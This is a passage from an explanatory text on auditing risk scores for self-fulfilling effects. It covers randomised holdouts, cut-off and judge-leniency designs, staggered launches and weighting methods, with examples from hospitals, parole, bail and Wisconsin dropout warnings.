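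A larger group makes the next model more accurate for everyone, but it also means more people miss the benefit of a useful score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that with a well-chosen group size, the total loss grows roughly in proportion to N^(2/3) for a population of N. A population eight times as large would have about four times the loss, or half as much per person. They also provide methods for estimating the best size and demonstrate them on a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy.

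This keeps the score's effects out of future models' training data, but not the effects of doctors' older habits. If doctors would refuse poor-outlook patients even without a score, they will refuse them in the holdout group too, and the new model will learn a 70% risk. To estimate people's risk if they are helped, the organisation must make sure a random share of them gets the help.

In the running example, the hospital could treat a random 50 of the 1,000 poor-outlook patients it would otherwise refuse each year. About 20 of the 50 would do badly, instead of 35 if refused. The estimated risk with treatment would be 40%, give or take 14 percentage points after one year and 7 after four. Even the first year's result would cast serious doubt on a retrained model that gave these patients a 70% risk with treatment. When developers retrained the model to predict risk with treatment, they would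 count each of the 50 patients 20 times, because the hospital treated a random one in 20.

The group should be permanent, because a one-off trial cannot detect later changes in how well the help works. In the earlier ECMO example, results from a small group that still received the treatment would have shown when better technology began to save people the model had predicted would die. But the hospital should choose new members at random from new patients, so that the same people aren't disadvantaged year after year by having their care decided without the score.

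### Measuring accuracy with both groups of a trial

Researchers can also use a trial of help to measure a score's accuracy more fairly. AUC depends on who got help, so to measure how well a score predicts risk without help, they normally use only the control group, which wastes the data on everyone who got help.

Chen and colleagues devised a method called nuisance parameter weighting that uses both groups. It reweights the people who were helped so that they resemble how they would have looked without help.

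1. Calculate the AUC in the control group as usual.
2. Use the control group to estimate each helped person's risk without help. Someone with an estimated risk of 70% counts as 0.7 of a bad outcome and 0.3 of a good one. Calculate an AUC with these weights.
3. Separately, estimate how much the help changed each person's risk, and use that to correct the outcomes actually observed in the helped group. Calculate another AUC.
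4. Average the AUCs from steps 2 and 3, then combine the result with the control group's AUC in proportion to the sizes of the two groups.

In the running example, treatment lowers a poor-outlook patient's risk by 30 percentage points. Step 3 therefore adds 0.3 to the outcome of each treated patient in this group, so a bad outcome counts as 1.3 and a good one as 0.3. Since 40% of these patients do badly, the average is 0.4 × 1.3 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.7, which is their risk without treatment. After the same correction for the good-outlook group, the AUC among treated patients rises from 0.62 to 0.70, matching the control group. Averaging the uncorrected AUCs of the treated and control groups would have given 0.66 if the two were the same size.

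Chen and colleagues tested the method on a trial at Michigan Medicine, a university hospital system. The trial randomised which of 1,518 discharged patients received follow-up phone calls meant to prevent an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. The hospital wanted to know whether a newer risk model predicted readmission better than the index it was using. To have an 80% chance of detecting the newer model's advantage, a study would need more than 1,000 patients if it used only the control group's data, but 200 if it used the method.

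The gain depends on accurate estimates of each person's risk and benefit, which are hard to get from a small trial. In simulations, the gain shrank as those estimates became noisier. An auditor of a gate that refuses people may also need to swap the roles of the two groups, because the audit should then measure how well the score predicts risk with help. The auditor can use the same trial to check whether the score sends help to the people who benefit most, by comparing outcomes with and without help at each level of the score.

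### What chance may decide

The ethics of a trial depend partly on what would happen without it. Suppose a hospital randomly picks 42 of 84 patients with a poor outlook to treat, and refuses treatment to the rest. The trial causes about 13 extra bad outcomes if the hospital would otherwise have treated all 84, and prevents about 13 if it would otherwise have treated none.

Scarcity can therefore justify a lottery. If a hospital has 300 places for 1,000 patients with similar claims, it has to refuse 700 however it chooses. Drawing lots gives each patient the same chance and lets the hospital measure the treatment's effect. Similarly, the South African lender's trial took no loan away from anyone who would normally have qualified. Chen and colleagues note that a lottery also keeps staff as busy as before, whereas pausing a service to test a score could leave them with nothing to do.

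The argument is weaker if the organisation already knows who would benefit more. If the hospital in the running example knew that patients with a poor outlook gain more from treatment, it would have no good medical reason to draw lots between the two groups, though it could still draw lots among patients in the same group.

Researchers must not randomise whether a patient is taken off life support. Someone assigned to withdrawal would usually die, and someone assigned to continued treatment might survive in a condition they would have refused. The decision should depend on the patient's prognosis and wishes. A hospital group could instead randomise which of its hospitals add a new score to their formal assessment, or which ones wait longer before deciding when the signs are unclear. This is still risky because a new score could lead to more withdrawals among patients with an indeterminate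 prognosis. The trial should forbid withdrawal based on the score alone, and an independent committee should review deaths as they occur.

Randomising the prediction raises a different problem, because it means telling people something nobody has grounds to believe. If a family agrees to stop treatment after hearing a forecast produced by a coin toss, they have not given informed consent. Warning people that some forecasts are random would be more honest, but doctors and families might then disregard the real ones too. OPAB in its basic form is therefore unsuitable for grave medical decisions. It fits cases where a wrong prediction does little damage and its effects are easy to reverse, such as the order in which an agency calls its clients.

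Hiding a score at random is easier to defend than inventing one, since staff without the score decide as they did before. Where the stakes are moderate, an organisation could instead choose at random which of two equally accurate models its staff see. Such models can give very different forecasts for the same person, as the coma models in the previous section did. Staff would see a genuine forecast either way, and any difference in outcomes would still show that the forecast had an effect.

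The trials handled consent differently. The University of Michigan's ethics board classed the phone-call trial as quality improvement and waived consent, because the hospital already made such calls. Utah defendants did not know whether the judge had seen their score. The South African applicants, who had asked only for a loan and not to join an experiment, never learned that chance had played a part in the decision, and the expensive credit may have raised their stress. Waiving consent is easiest to justify when the organisation treats every participant in a way it might ordinarily have done, and when telling people would spoil the result, though it could still tell them afterwards.

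Some effects will be too small to detect without experimenting on more people than an organisation could afford or ethically include. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that using a model may then be inappropriate unless researchers can check its effects without an experiment, for example by comparing people on either side of an existing cut-off.

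## Using cut-offs, differing decision-makers and staggered launches

An auditor who cannot run an experiment can still estimate what refusal does to people, because some of an organisation's ordinary decisions are nearly random. If a hospital's rule is to refuse treatment to anyone scored above 30%, patients at 29% and 31% have nearly the same outlook, but most at 29% get treatment and most at 31% do not. A prisoner's chance of parole can depend on which board member is free that day. One clinic may start using a score a year before a similar clinic does.

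### Comparing people just either side of a cut-off

Economists call this design regression discontinuity. It needs exact scores and a cut-off that staff really apply.

1. Find out which cut-off applied on which dates, and collect the scores, decisions and outcomes of people near it.
2. Plot the share of people who got help at each score. If the share does not drop at the cut-off, the gate is not changing decisions there.
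3. Plot the rate of bad outcomes in the same way and measure the jump at the cut-off.
4. Divide the jump in bad outcomes by the drop in the share who got help.

Suppose that bad outcomes jump from 48% just below the hospital's cut-off to 63% just above it, while the share of patients who get treatment falls from 90% to 40%. Then

effect of help = (63% − 48%) / (90% − 40%) = 30 percentage points

Of every 100 patients near the cut-off, 40 would get treatment on either side of it and 10 on neither side. The 15 extra bad outcomes must come from the other 50, who get treatment only if they score below the cut-off, so treatment lowers their risk by 30 percentage points. If treatment works equally well for everyone near the cut-off, the risk for the whole group is 45% with treatment and 75% without it.

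Real risk also rises with the score, and an auditor could mistake that slope for a jump. Suppose each extra point on the score goes with an extra point of real risk. Patients scored at 30–35% would then do about 5 points worse than patients scored at 25–30% even if the hospital had no cut-off. A plain comparison of the two bands would show a gap of 20 points instead of 15, and the estimated effect of treatment would be 40 points instead of 30. Researchers avoid this by fitting a separate straight line on each side, using only people within a distance h of the cut-off c:

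outcome = a + jump × [1 if above c] + b × (score − c) + d × (score − c) × [1 if above c]

A narrower band reduces the error from fitting a straight line to a curve, which is roughly proportional to the square of the band's width, but it leaves fewer people to compare. Detecting a difference between 48% and 63% with 80% power takes 171 people on each side in a plain comparison. Fitting the lines roughly quadruples that, to nearly 700 on each side, all close to the cut-off.

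The design assumes that outcomes would have changed smoothly with the score without the cut-off. This assumption fails if staff can adjust the score. A doctor who wants to treat a patient scored at 31% might re-enter a blood pressure reading until the score falls to 29%, so the patients just below the cut-off would include those doctors thought most worth treating. An auditor can look for an unusually large number of people just below the cut-off, and for jumps there in characteristics the gate cannot have changed, such as age. The auditor can also repeat the analysis with other bandwidths, and at false cut-offs, where outcomes should not jump.

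A different failure occurs when something besides treatment also changes at the cut-off. If nurses check less often on patients above 30%, the 15-point jump is still the harm the gate causes near the cut-off, but dividing it by the drop in treatment wrongly attributes all of that harm to the lost treatment.

The cut-off design compares people from the same period, so it can detect harm from a gate that has been in place for years, which a before-and-after comparison would miss. It cannot detect harm from refusals that don't depend on the cut-off.

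### A real risk score with two cut-offs

In Pennsylvania, prisoners take the Level of Service Inventory – Revised (LSI-R), a test of their risk of reoffending, before their parole hearing. Between 2005 and 2019, the result almost entirely determined how closely officers supervised them after release. Parolees with low scores met their officer every three months, those with medium scores every month, and those with high scores every two weeks. *Parole Supervision on the Margins* (LaForest-Tucker, 2024) compared people just above and just below each cut-off during their first year out.

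| Effect of a score just above the cut-off | Arrest or return to prison for breaking parole rules | Arrest alone |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly meetings instead of one every three months | −2.6 points | −0.6 points (no clear effect) |
| Meetings every two weeks instead of monthly | +2.0 points (marginally significant) | +2.1 points |

At the upper cut-off the score was slightly self-fulfilling, because a marginally worse score led to closer supervision, which led to more arrests. At the lower cut-off, a worse score made the predicted outcome less likely. The two cut-offs were of the same kind, so an auditor who had tested only one would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. The evidence for the harmful effect comes from a preliminary draft, and LaForest-Tucker cites an earlier study of two similar cut-offs in Washington State that found no effect at either.

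### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) from 2012 to 2023. It used more than 40 facts about each pupil in the middle grades to predict the chance of finishing high school on time. It labelled pupils high risk if that chance was below about 75.5%, low risk if it was above about 81.5%, and moderate risk in between. The department advised schools to attend to high-risk pupils first, so if the help works, the warnings should be what *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) calls "self-negating prophecies".

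The system ranked pupils fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, against 83% of those at moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those at high risk. To test whether the labels had any effect, the researchers compared pupils within one percentage point of each cut-off.

| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduating on time | 95% confidence interval | Pupils in the comparison |
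|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

Both estimates suggest that the labels helped, but they may have had no effect. The state had scores and outcomes for about 215,000 pupils, but very few were close enough to a cut-off to inform the estimates. A study with an interval as wide as the one for the high-risk label would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it were about 10 percentage points. An effect half that size would still matter a great deal, since 5 points is roughly the gap in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th.

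The researchers could not complete the last step, dividing by the change in help. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state never told schools exactly how to act on the scores and never systematically recorded what they did. The label may have brought pupils no extra help, or help that did not work. Counsellors may also have relied on the exact score rather than the label, and that score barely differs between pupils just above and just below a cut-off. Two randomised trials of similar systems, in 73 and 41 schools, had found little effect after one or two years, though neither lasted long enough to measure graduation properly.

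DEWS also consistently predicted too few graduations. For example, white pupils with a predicted chance of about 35% graduated about 80% of the time. Most of this gap was probably the model's own error. When a score directs help to the pupils who need it most, effective help could also produce a gap in this direction. But to explain the whole gap, help would have had to raise these pupils' chances by about 45 percentage points, and the results near the cut-offs don't suggest an effect that large.

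Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that a system using data on whole schools or districts would find likely dropouts in Wisconsin just as reliably and would be easier to act on. In the study's data, five schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts.

### When the model or the cut-off keeps changing

The standard design assumes a fixed model and a fixed cut-off. Hospitals often change both, and often base the changes on earlier patients' results. One patient's treatment can then affect the next patient's score, so the scores are no longer independent.

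In *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025) propose a way around this that uses the scores each patient would have had at other times.

1. Keep every version of the model and every cut-off, and calculate each patient's score under all of them, measured from the cut-off in force at the time.
2. Fit a model of the outcome to these sets of scores, with separate curves for treated and untreated patients. The versions usually resemble each other, so a few summary numbers can replace hundreds of nearly identical scores.
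3. Use the model to predict each patient's outcome with and without treatment.
4. Average the difference, giving most weight to patients whose score under the current version is close to the current cut-off.

Changes to the cut-off can even improve the estimate, because the records then include similar patients who received different care. For example, a patient with a 12% risk is treated while the cut-off is 10% but not after it rises to 15%.

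The researchers tested the method on simulated patients with characteristics from a US health survey. In one simulation, a clinic referred patients at high risk of heart disease to a prevention programme, and moved its cut-off after every 100 patients to keep referrals at 30%. The cut-off rose from 10% to about 18%. After 3,000 patients, the method estimated that a referral raised attendance by 24.0 points, close to the true figure of 24.7. It was less accurate when the clinic recalibrated the model itself, estimating 13.2 points when the true effect was 9.0, although the confidence interval included the true value. Across 2,000 repetitions, the method had smaller errors than four standard alternatives.

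The method assumes that treatment works as well for later patients as for earlier ones, which may not be true if new technology is introduced. It also assumes that one patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome, which could be false if places are short. The method estimates the effect of being marked for treatment, not of receiving it. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues advise hospitals to wait before making the first update, and to keep updates small and spaced out, because a model updated after every few patients can end up fitting random noise. They have not yet applied the method to a hospital's own records.

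### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

When chance decides who handles a case, an auditor can compare the people who got a lenient official with those who got a strict one. Suppose a strict parole board member releases 50% of prisoners and a lenient colleague releases 70%. If 44% of the strict member's prisoners later reoffend and 40% of the lenient member's do, then

effect of release = (40% − 44%) / (70% − 50%) = −20 percentage points

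This is the effect on the 20 prisoners in 100 whose release depends on who hears the case. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) explains how to do the same with many officials.

1. Learn how the organisation assigns cases, and identify which officials could have received each one. Board members may cover only certain prisons in certain years, for example.
2. Measure each official's leniency relative to the others who could have had the same case, leaving out the decision in the case itself.
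3. Check that lenient and strict officials received similar people.
4. Estimate how outcomes change with leniency, and divide by how much the chance of help changes with it.

Leaving out the person's own case matters most when there are many officials with few cases each. If an official has handled ten cases, each release adds 10 percentage points to that official's release rate. The measure of leniency then partly reflects the person's own prospects, which moves the estimate towards the plain comparison of released and refused people. As a rule of thumb, about 1/F of that comparison's bias remains, where F is a standard statistic for how strongly the choice of official predicts the decision, so an F of 10 leaves about a tenth. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend an estimator called UJIVE, which removes the person's own case from the whole calculation. Removing it only from the official's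 average, and not also from the average of the official's group, can create a bias in the opposite direction.

The design also assumes that officials affect people only through the decision under study. A judge who detains more people and also sets higher fines would break this assumption.

Another assumption, monotonicity, is that a lenient official would help everyone whom a stricter one would help. If officials disagree about *whom* to help, the estimated effect can have the wrong sign. Suppose that out of every 100 prisoners, board member B would release 20 whom member A would refuse, and A would release 10 whom B would refuse. Release lowers reoffending by 10 points for the 20 and by 40 points for the 10. Compared with A's decisions, B's prevent two offences among the 20 but lead to four more among the 10, so B's prisoners commit two more offences per 100 than A's. Since B also releases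 10 more people per 100, release seems to raise the risk by 20 points (two offences divided by 10 releases), although it lowers the risk for both the 20 and the 10.

Such disagreements are common. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a study of radiologists in which differences in skill explained about 40% of the variation in leniency. They also show that a weaker condition is enough, namely that for each person, the officials who would help are more lenient on average than those who would refuse. Evidence from courts where several judges vote on the same case suggests that judges violate the strict assumption, but not badly enough to distort the results much.

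An auditor can test the weaker condition by using the same method to estimate a share, such as the share of women, among people for whom the decision depended on which official handled the case. If the estimate is below 0% or above 100%, at least one of the assumptions is false. The test detects only severe failures. The auditor can also use the estimated shares to see which kinds of people the result describes.

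### Does refusing parole make people reoffend?

Researchers have used these designs to study parole in several places. The four studies below provide evidence on how refusing parole affects outcomes, but not on whether a risk score leads to refusal, because none of them isolates refusals caused by a modern score.

In *Parole, Recidivism, and the Role of Supervised Transition* (2022), Arbour and Marchand studied 10,366 hearings in Quebec, where the parole board assigned members to cases according to their workload. LaForest-Tucker used differences in leniency among board members in Pennsylvania and among the examiners who sit with them. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) used the fact that judges in Israeli courts refused parole more often the more cases they had heard since their last break. Ilyana Kuziemko's 2013 study of Georgia used a parole board's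 points system, in which prisoners on either side of a cut-off served different terms, and a mass release in 1981.

| Place | Effect of earlier release | Does refusal raise the risk of reoffending? |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec | −8.7 points within five years of the hearing (95% interval −16.7 to −0.7) | Yes, mainly for low-risk prisoners |
| Israel | −60 points by 2013 | Yes, but the size is hard to believe |
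| Pennsylvania | +6 points in the first year after release, +3 points within five years of the hearing, neither clearly different from zero | No sign of it |
| Georgia | +1.3 points within three years for each month less in prison | No, it lowers the risk |

The Quebec result is the best support for the claim that refusing parole can cause reoffending. Paroled prisoners left after a third of their sentence, while those refused usually left after two-thirds. Because the researchers counted new crimes from the hearing date for both groups, the refused prisoners had less time free to reoffend, yet they reoffended more. Among prisoners with below-median risk scores, parole cut reoffending by 12.1 points. Among the rest, the estimate was a fall of 3.6 points, but the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 13 to a rise of about 6.

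Quebec's parole system is unusually supportive. Only about 23% of eligible prisoners get parole, but three-quarters of those who do must live in a halfway house, where staff help them find work and housing. Arbour and Marchand estimate that for people who would otherwise have stayed in prison, release to a halfway house lowered reoffending by about 12 percentage points. Because these people got both early release and practical support, a parole system that offers only release might not have the same effect.

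Parole boards in Pennsylvania release 60% of prisoners at their first hearing, and being refused added about 10 months in prison. In their first year out, people released early were 7 percentage points more likely to return to prison for breaking parole rules and 9 points more likely to have a minor violation on record. Both effects are statistically significant. LaForest-Tucker also looked at a two-year period starting five years after the hearing, by which time prisoners with short enough sentences left to serve had finished them. Those released early were 14 points more likely to reoffend, but the estimate is imprecise. Age may explain part of the pattern, because people who leave prison later are older and older people offend less.

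The Israeli estimate, like Quebec's, suggests that parole reduces returns to prison, but it cannot be accepted as it stands. Each extra percentage point in the chance of parole was associated with a fall of 0.6 points in the chance of returning to prison. For someone whose release depended on how recently the judges had taken a break, that means a fall of 60 points, although only 42% of the prisoners in the study returned to prison at all. Critics of the underlying finding argue that prisoners with lawyers tend to appear soon after a break, and that judges may plan their sessions around how long cases take. Meier and colleagues' result held after they adjusted for lawyers, but the estimate will be wrong if the order of cases isn't random for some other reason.

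The Georgia study suggests that refusing parole can affect reoffending in two opposite ways. Longer time in prison reduced reoffending, but when the state took away some prisoners' chance of parole, those prisoners took part in fewer programmes and reoffended more. Louisiana's ban on parole hearings for people with poor scores removes the same incentive to take part, so it could raise their risk of reoffending even if the extra months in prison lower it.

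Meier and colleagues also describe a French study that used the gradual spread of electronic monitoring across the country. Reoffending within five years was 11% lower among people who wore a tag instead of going to prison.

In Quebec, the reoffending rate was 25.5 percentage points lower among released prisoners than among those refused release. When the researchers adjusted for eight recorded risk scores, the gap shrank to 8.5 points, almost exactly the leniency design's estimate. The board's reasons for refusing people therefore seem to have been mostly recorded in their files, but an auditor elsewhere could not assume this.

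### Detention before trial

Whether a bail risk score may cause the outcome it predicts depends on which outcome that is. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, compared defendants who happened to come before strict bail judges with those who came before lenient ones. Detention made conviction more likely, mainly because more defendants pleaded guilty. Stevenson (2016), in *Distortion of Justice*, found that detention in Philadelphia also raised the chance of conviction, by 6.6 percentage points from an average of 50%.

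The effect of pretrial release on new offences depends on when researchers count them. *Evaluating the Costs and Benefits of Pretrial Detention and Release* quotes figures from research by Dobbie and colleagues. Release raised the chance of a new arrest before the case ended by 13.4 percentage points, because people in jail can seldom be arrested. It lowered the chance of a new arrest after the case ended by 15.0 percentage points, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

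Detention prevents arrest before trial and hides what the defendant would have done, so a bail score that predicts pretrial arrest is not self-fulfilling in the usual way. A score that predicts arrest over several years could be self-fulfilling, depending on how much of that time falls after the case. Detention can also distort later scores. Many bail scores count past convictions, so someone who pleads guilty to get out of jail will be rated riskier the next time.

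Stevenson's data also illustrate the problem of monotonicity. The magistrate who was most lenient on shoplifting was the strictest on robbery, and the one most lenient on robbery was strict on drug possession. Stevenson allowed for this by measuring leniency separately for different charges. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) later applied a more sensitive test to the same data and rejected the design's assumptions for robbery, drug selling and drug possession. The finding on conviction is more credible because it appeared in two studies, but its exact size is uncertain.

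### Comparing sites that launched at different times

If an organisation introduces a score in some places before others, the later sites can show what would have happened without it.

1. List every site with its launch date, and note why it launched then.
2. Record the share of people helped and the rate of bad outcomes at each site in each period, from well before the first launch.
3. For each launch, subtract the change at sites that had not yet launched from the change at the new site.
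4. Average the results over all launches.

The comparison assumes that outcomes at the two kinds of site would have moved in parallel without the score. Only sites that have not yet launched the score should serve as the comparison, because its effects can grow over time. Suppose bad outcomes at two hospitals would have stayed at 40% without the score, and the score adds 5 percentage points at each hospital in its first year and 15 in its second.

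| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, which launches in year 2 | 40% | 45% | 55% |
| Hospital B, which launches in year 3 | 40% | 40% | 45% |

In year 2, bad outcomes rise by 5 points at A and stay level at B, so comparing the two sites gives the right answer for A's first year. In year 3, they rise by 5 points at B but by 10 at A. An auditor who used A as the comparison would wrongly conclude that the launch at B had prevented bad outcomes in 5% of patients. Common regression methods include such comparisons in their averages without warning, so the auditor should ask which sites served as controls.

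Launch dates are rarely random. A hospital may buy a triage score because it is running out of beds, and the shortage would have worsened outcomes even without the score. Another may buy one after an unusually bad year, and its outcomes would probably have improved the next year anyway, which could hide harm caused by the score.

California's experience in 2020 shows how hard it can be to separate a policy's effects from those of its circumstances. When the pandemic began, the state's courts set bail at zero for most offences. *What Happened When California Suspended Bail During COVID?*, a PPIC report by Premkumar, Skelton and colleagues, found that over the next 10 weeks the chance of a new arrest within 30 days rose by 8.2 percentage points. But the pandemic was also disrupting work, policing and public services. Counties ended their zero-bail orders at different times, which provides a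 second test, and the report found that lifting the orders had no significant effect on new arrests. If zero bail alone had caused the rise, we would expect ending it to bring arrests back down, unless its effects had become permanent.

A comparison group within each site gives some protection against other changes there, because anything that affects both groups equally, such as a new sheriff, cancels out. Albright (2025) studied a Kentucky programme that automatically released people arrested for minor offences, and compared them with ineligible defendants in the same county. The share of eligible defendants released without financial conditions rose by 50 points, so the programme almost certainly changed decisions. In an audit of a risk score, people with good scores can serve as the comparison group, as they do in a before-and-after comparison at a single site.

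A change that appears as soon as a reform starts is easier to attribute to the reform than one that grows over the following years, when other things have had time to change. Jelveh and Becker examined a 2017 reform in Maryland that restricted what courts could use money bail for. The share of defendants released rose by about 10 percentage points when the reform took effect, and the rise later roughly doubled. They detected no increase in new arrests.

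An auditor should also check whether outcomes at early and late sites were already diverging before the first launch. When there are few sites, one unusual hospital can produce the whole result, so repeating the analysis while leaving out each site in turn is worthwhile. Like other comparisons that start at a launch, this one misses inherited self-fulfilment.

### People far from the cut-off

A cut-off estimate describes people close to the cut-off and provides very little information about people far beyond it, who receive the most pessimistic predictions. Suppose a hospital refuses 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have scores just above its 30% cut-off, and the auditor finds that treatment lowers the risk of those 100 by 30 percentage points. With the same data at the cut-off, the refusals could cause 30 bad outcomes if treatment would not help the other 900, or 480 if it would lower their risk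 by 50 points each.

The benefit could be larger or smaller for patients with scores far above the cut-off. In the running example, the patients with the worst outlook had the most to gain, but among the cardiac-arrest patients with two or more signs of severe brain damage, continued life support led to no good recoveries. The lines fitted on each side of a cut-off show whether the benefit is growing or shrinking at that point, but extending them from a score of 31% to one of 80% is guesswork.

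Leniency designs have the same limitation, because they leave out anyone whom every official would refuse. LaForest-Tucker notes that the Pennsylvania results do not apply to very high-risk prisoners with poor conduct. In Quebec, the estimate for the higher-risk half was too imprecise to be useful.

An auditor can sometimes estimate the treatment's effect at additional scores by finding a site with a higher cut-off, a period when the cut-off was higher, or an official who helped people with very poor scores. The audit report should state the range of scores that the estimates cover. If no patient with a score above 60% has ever received the treatment, none of these designs can estimate its effect on those patients, however many patients the hospital has records for.

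## Estimating risk under help from existing records

Auditors can use cut-offs and differences between officials to measure what help does, but only for people whose cases could have been decided either way. They often need an estimate for everyone the organisation refused, and ordinary records can sometimes provide one. Researchers use the term "prediction under intervention" for estimating a person's risk if they follow a stated course of treatment. When the treatment is the help that a gate controls, the estimate is the risk under help.

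Estimating risk with and without treatment is simple with data from a randomised trial. Researchers can fit one prediction model to the people who received the treatment and another to those who did not, as Lin, Sperrin and colleagues (2021) explain in *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*. In ordinary records, staff chose whom to treat, so adding treatment to a risk model as another input can give absurd results. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, use the example of Jane, an invented 65-year-old with diabetes and raised blood pressure. A conventional model put her ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease at 15.3% without blood-pressure drugs and 17.7% with them, although trials show that the drugs lower the risk. Doctors prescribe the drugs to people already at greater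 risk, so in the records the drugs are associated with more disease.

A sound estimate of this kind should not drift when the organisation changes its policy, unlike the retrained scores described earlier. Balcarcel and colleagues therefore recommend such models for intensive care.

### The decision, its date and its causes

The auditor first chooses one decision and the date on which it was open. Suppose a hospital decides on day one but treatment starts on day four. If the auditor sorts patients by whether they ever received treatment, everyone who died in the first three days counts as untreated, and the treatment looks better than it is. Follow-up should start on day one for everyone, and patients who were approved but died waiting should count as approved. The auditor also needs to define the help exactly, since "a transplant now" and "a transplant at some point" are different treatments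 with different risks.

Next comes a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. For the hospital it might contain these arrows:

- score → treatment → outcome
- kidney disease → treatment, and kidney disease → outcome
- doctor on duty → treatment
- treatment → blood pressure the next day → outcome

The auditor has to adjust for kidney disease, because it affects both who gets treatment and how patients fare. Adjusting for the next day's blood pressure would be a mistake, like matching patients on a do-not-resuscitate order. Which doctor is on duty affects only the treatment decision, so adjusting for it would remove no bias and would make the estimate less precise.

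The list of common causes should come from the people who made the decisions, because a database contains only what somebody recorded. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) mentions informal impressions of frailty and family wishes that are never recorded in the chart.

### Weighting the overrides

In a new version of the running example, the score marks 1,000 poor-outlook patients for refusal, but staff override it and treat 100 of them. Of those treated, 30% do badly, compared with 70% of the 900 whom the hospital refuses. The raw gap is 40 percentage points, but treatment lowers risk by only 30, because staff picked patients who already had better chances. The treated patients would have had a 60% risk without treatment, and the refused patients would have had a 40% risk with it.

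Weighting can correct the gap if the records contain the reason for the staff's choices. For example, if staff overrode the score more often for patients with healthy kidneys and otherwise chose at random, the records would need to include each patient's kidney function.

| | Healthy kidneys | Kidney disease |
|---|---|---|
| Treated after an override | 60 | 40 |
| Bad outcomes among them | 12 (20%) | 18 (45%) |
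| Refused | 180 | 720 |
| Chance of an override | 25% | 5.3% |
| Refused patients whom each treated patient represents | 3 | 18 |

The last row is the weight. If p is a person's chance of getting help, each helped person stands in for (1 − p)/p refused people of the same kind. The estimated risk under help for the 900 is therefore

(12 × 3 + 18 × 18) / 900 = 360 / 900 = 40%

This is the reweighting described earlier, which statisticians call inverse probability weighting. In real data, the auditor estimates p from many facts at once, as in propensity matching.

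Alternatively, the auditor can model the outcome. A model fitted to the treated patients here gives risks of 20% and 45% for the two kidney groups, and the auditor averages these in the proportions found among the refused patients: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 45% = 40%. With many characteristics the two methods can disagree, and some estimators combine them to give the right answer if either model is correct. *Making predictions under interventions*, a study of cardiovascular risk in New Zealand primary care, reports that results varied with the method. An auditor should use more than one method and treat a large disagreement as a warning.

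Weighting also makes the estimate less precise. In the example, 40 treated patients with kidney disease represent 720 refused ones. A standard measure of the remaining precision is the effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). Here it is 60, so the 100 overrides provide about as much information as 60 equally weighted patients would. The estimate of 40% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

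### Testing a score against risk under help

Testing a score only on people who got the help can be misleading. In the example, a score of 40% would seem 10 points too pessimistic because only 30% of the 100 treated patients did badly, although 40% is correct for the patients whom the hospital refused. With the weights, the 40% score passes and a retrained score of 70% is 30 points too high. Weighting also changes the AUC, from 0.73 in the raw records for all 2,000 patients to 0.61 when the records are weighted to show what would happen if everyone got treatment.

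Treatment decisions often recur over months or years. *Prediction Under Interventions* (Keogh and Van Geloven, 2024) presents a version of this test for such cases. It cites a review of 13 studies that made predictions under intervention, none of which had tested how well the predictions performed.

1. Choose a course of treatment, such as never having a transplant.
2. Follow each person until they depart from it, and ignore what happens to them afterwards.
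3. Weight those who remain by the inverse of their chance of having kept to it so far, given their recorded history up to that point. Someone with an 80% chance of staying untreated in the first month and a 50% chance in the second gets a weight of 1 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 2.5.
4. Compare the predictions with the weighted outcomes, using weighted versions of calibration and AUC.

The second step resembles censoring coma patients at withdrawal. The weights add a correction for changes in health over time, as when a liver patient deteriorates and so moves up the waiting list.

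In simulations, the method recovered the true performance of both good and bad models. The simpler comparison with people who happened to follow the treatment made a correct model look miscalibrated. When the simulations violated the method's assumptions, its results were biased too, but less than those of the simpler comparison in 58 of 64 cases.

They also applied it to 43,190 people who joined US liver transplant waiting lists between 2014 and 2019. The bad outcome was death, or removal from the list because of worsening health, within three years.

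| | Without a transplant | With a transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 54.1% | 11.7% |
| Observed risk ÷ predicted risk | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| AUC | 0.78 | 0.55 |

Both sets of predictions were close to the weighted outcomes on average. The model ranked patients well by their risk without a transplant, but its ranking by risk with a transplant was barely better than chance. A gate that used the second ranking to refuse transplants to the highest-risk patients would have had little basis for choosing them. An auditor who tested only the predictions of risk without a transplant would have missed this. The test used a random 30% of the same registry, so it does not show how the model would do elsewhere. It also relies on the registry having recorded what doctors considered.

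### Borrowing the effect from trials

When few of the people refused help ever got it, an auditor can take the effect of that help from trials. Researchers have often fixed the treatment effect in the model at the trial value, but Sperrin and colleagues show that this gives wrong estimates at repeat visits. In one example, such a model estimated Jane's risk on blood-pressure drugs at 12.8%. When she returned three months later with lower blood pressure, it estimated 11.1%, because it counted both the effect of the drugs and the fall in blood pressure they had caused.

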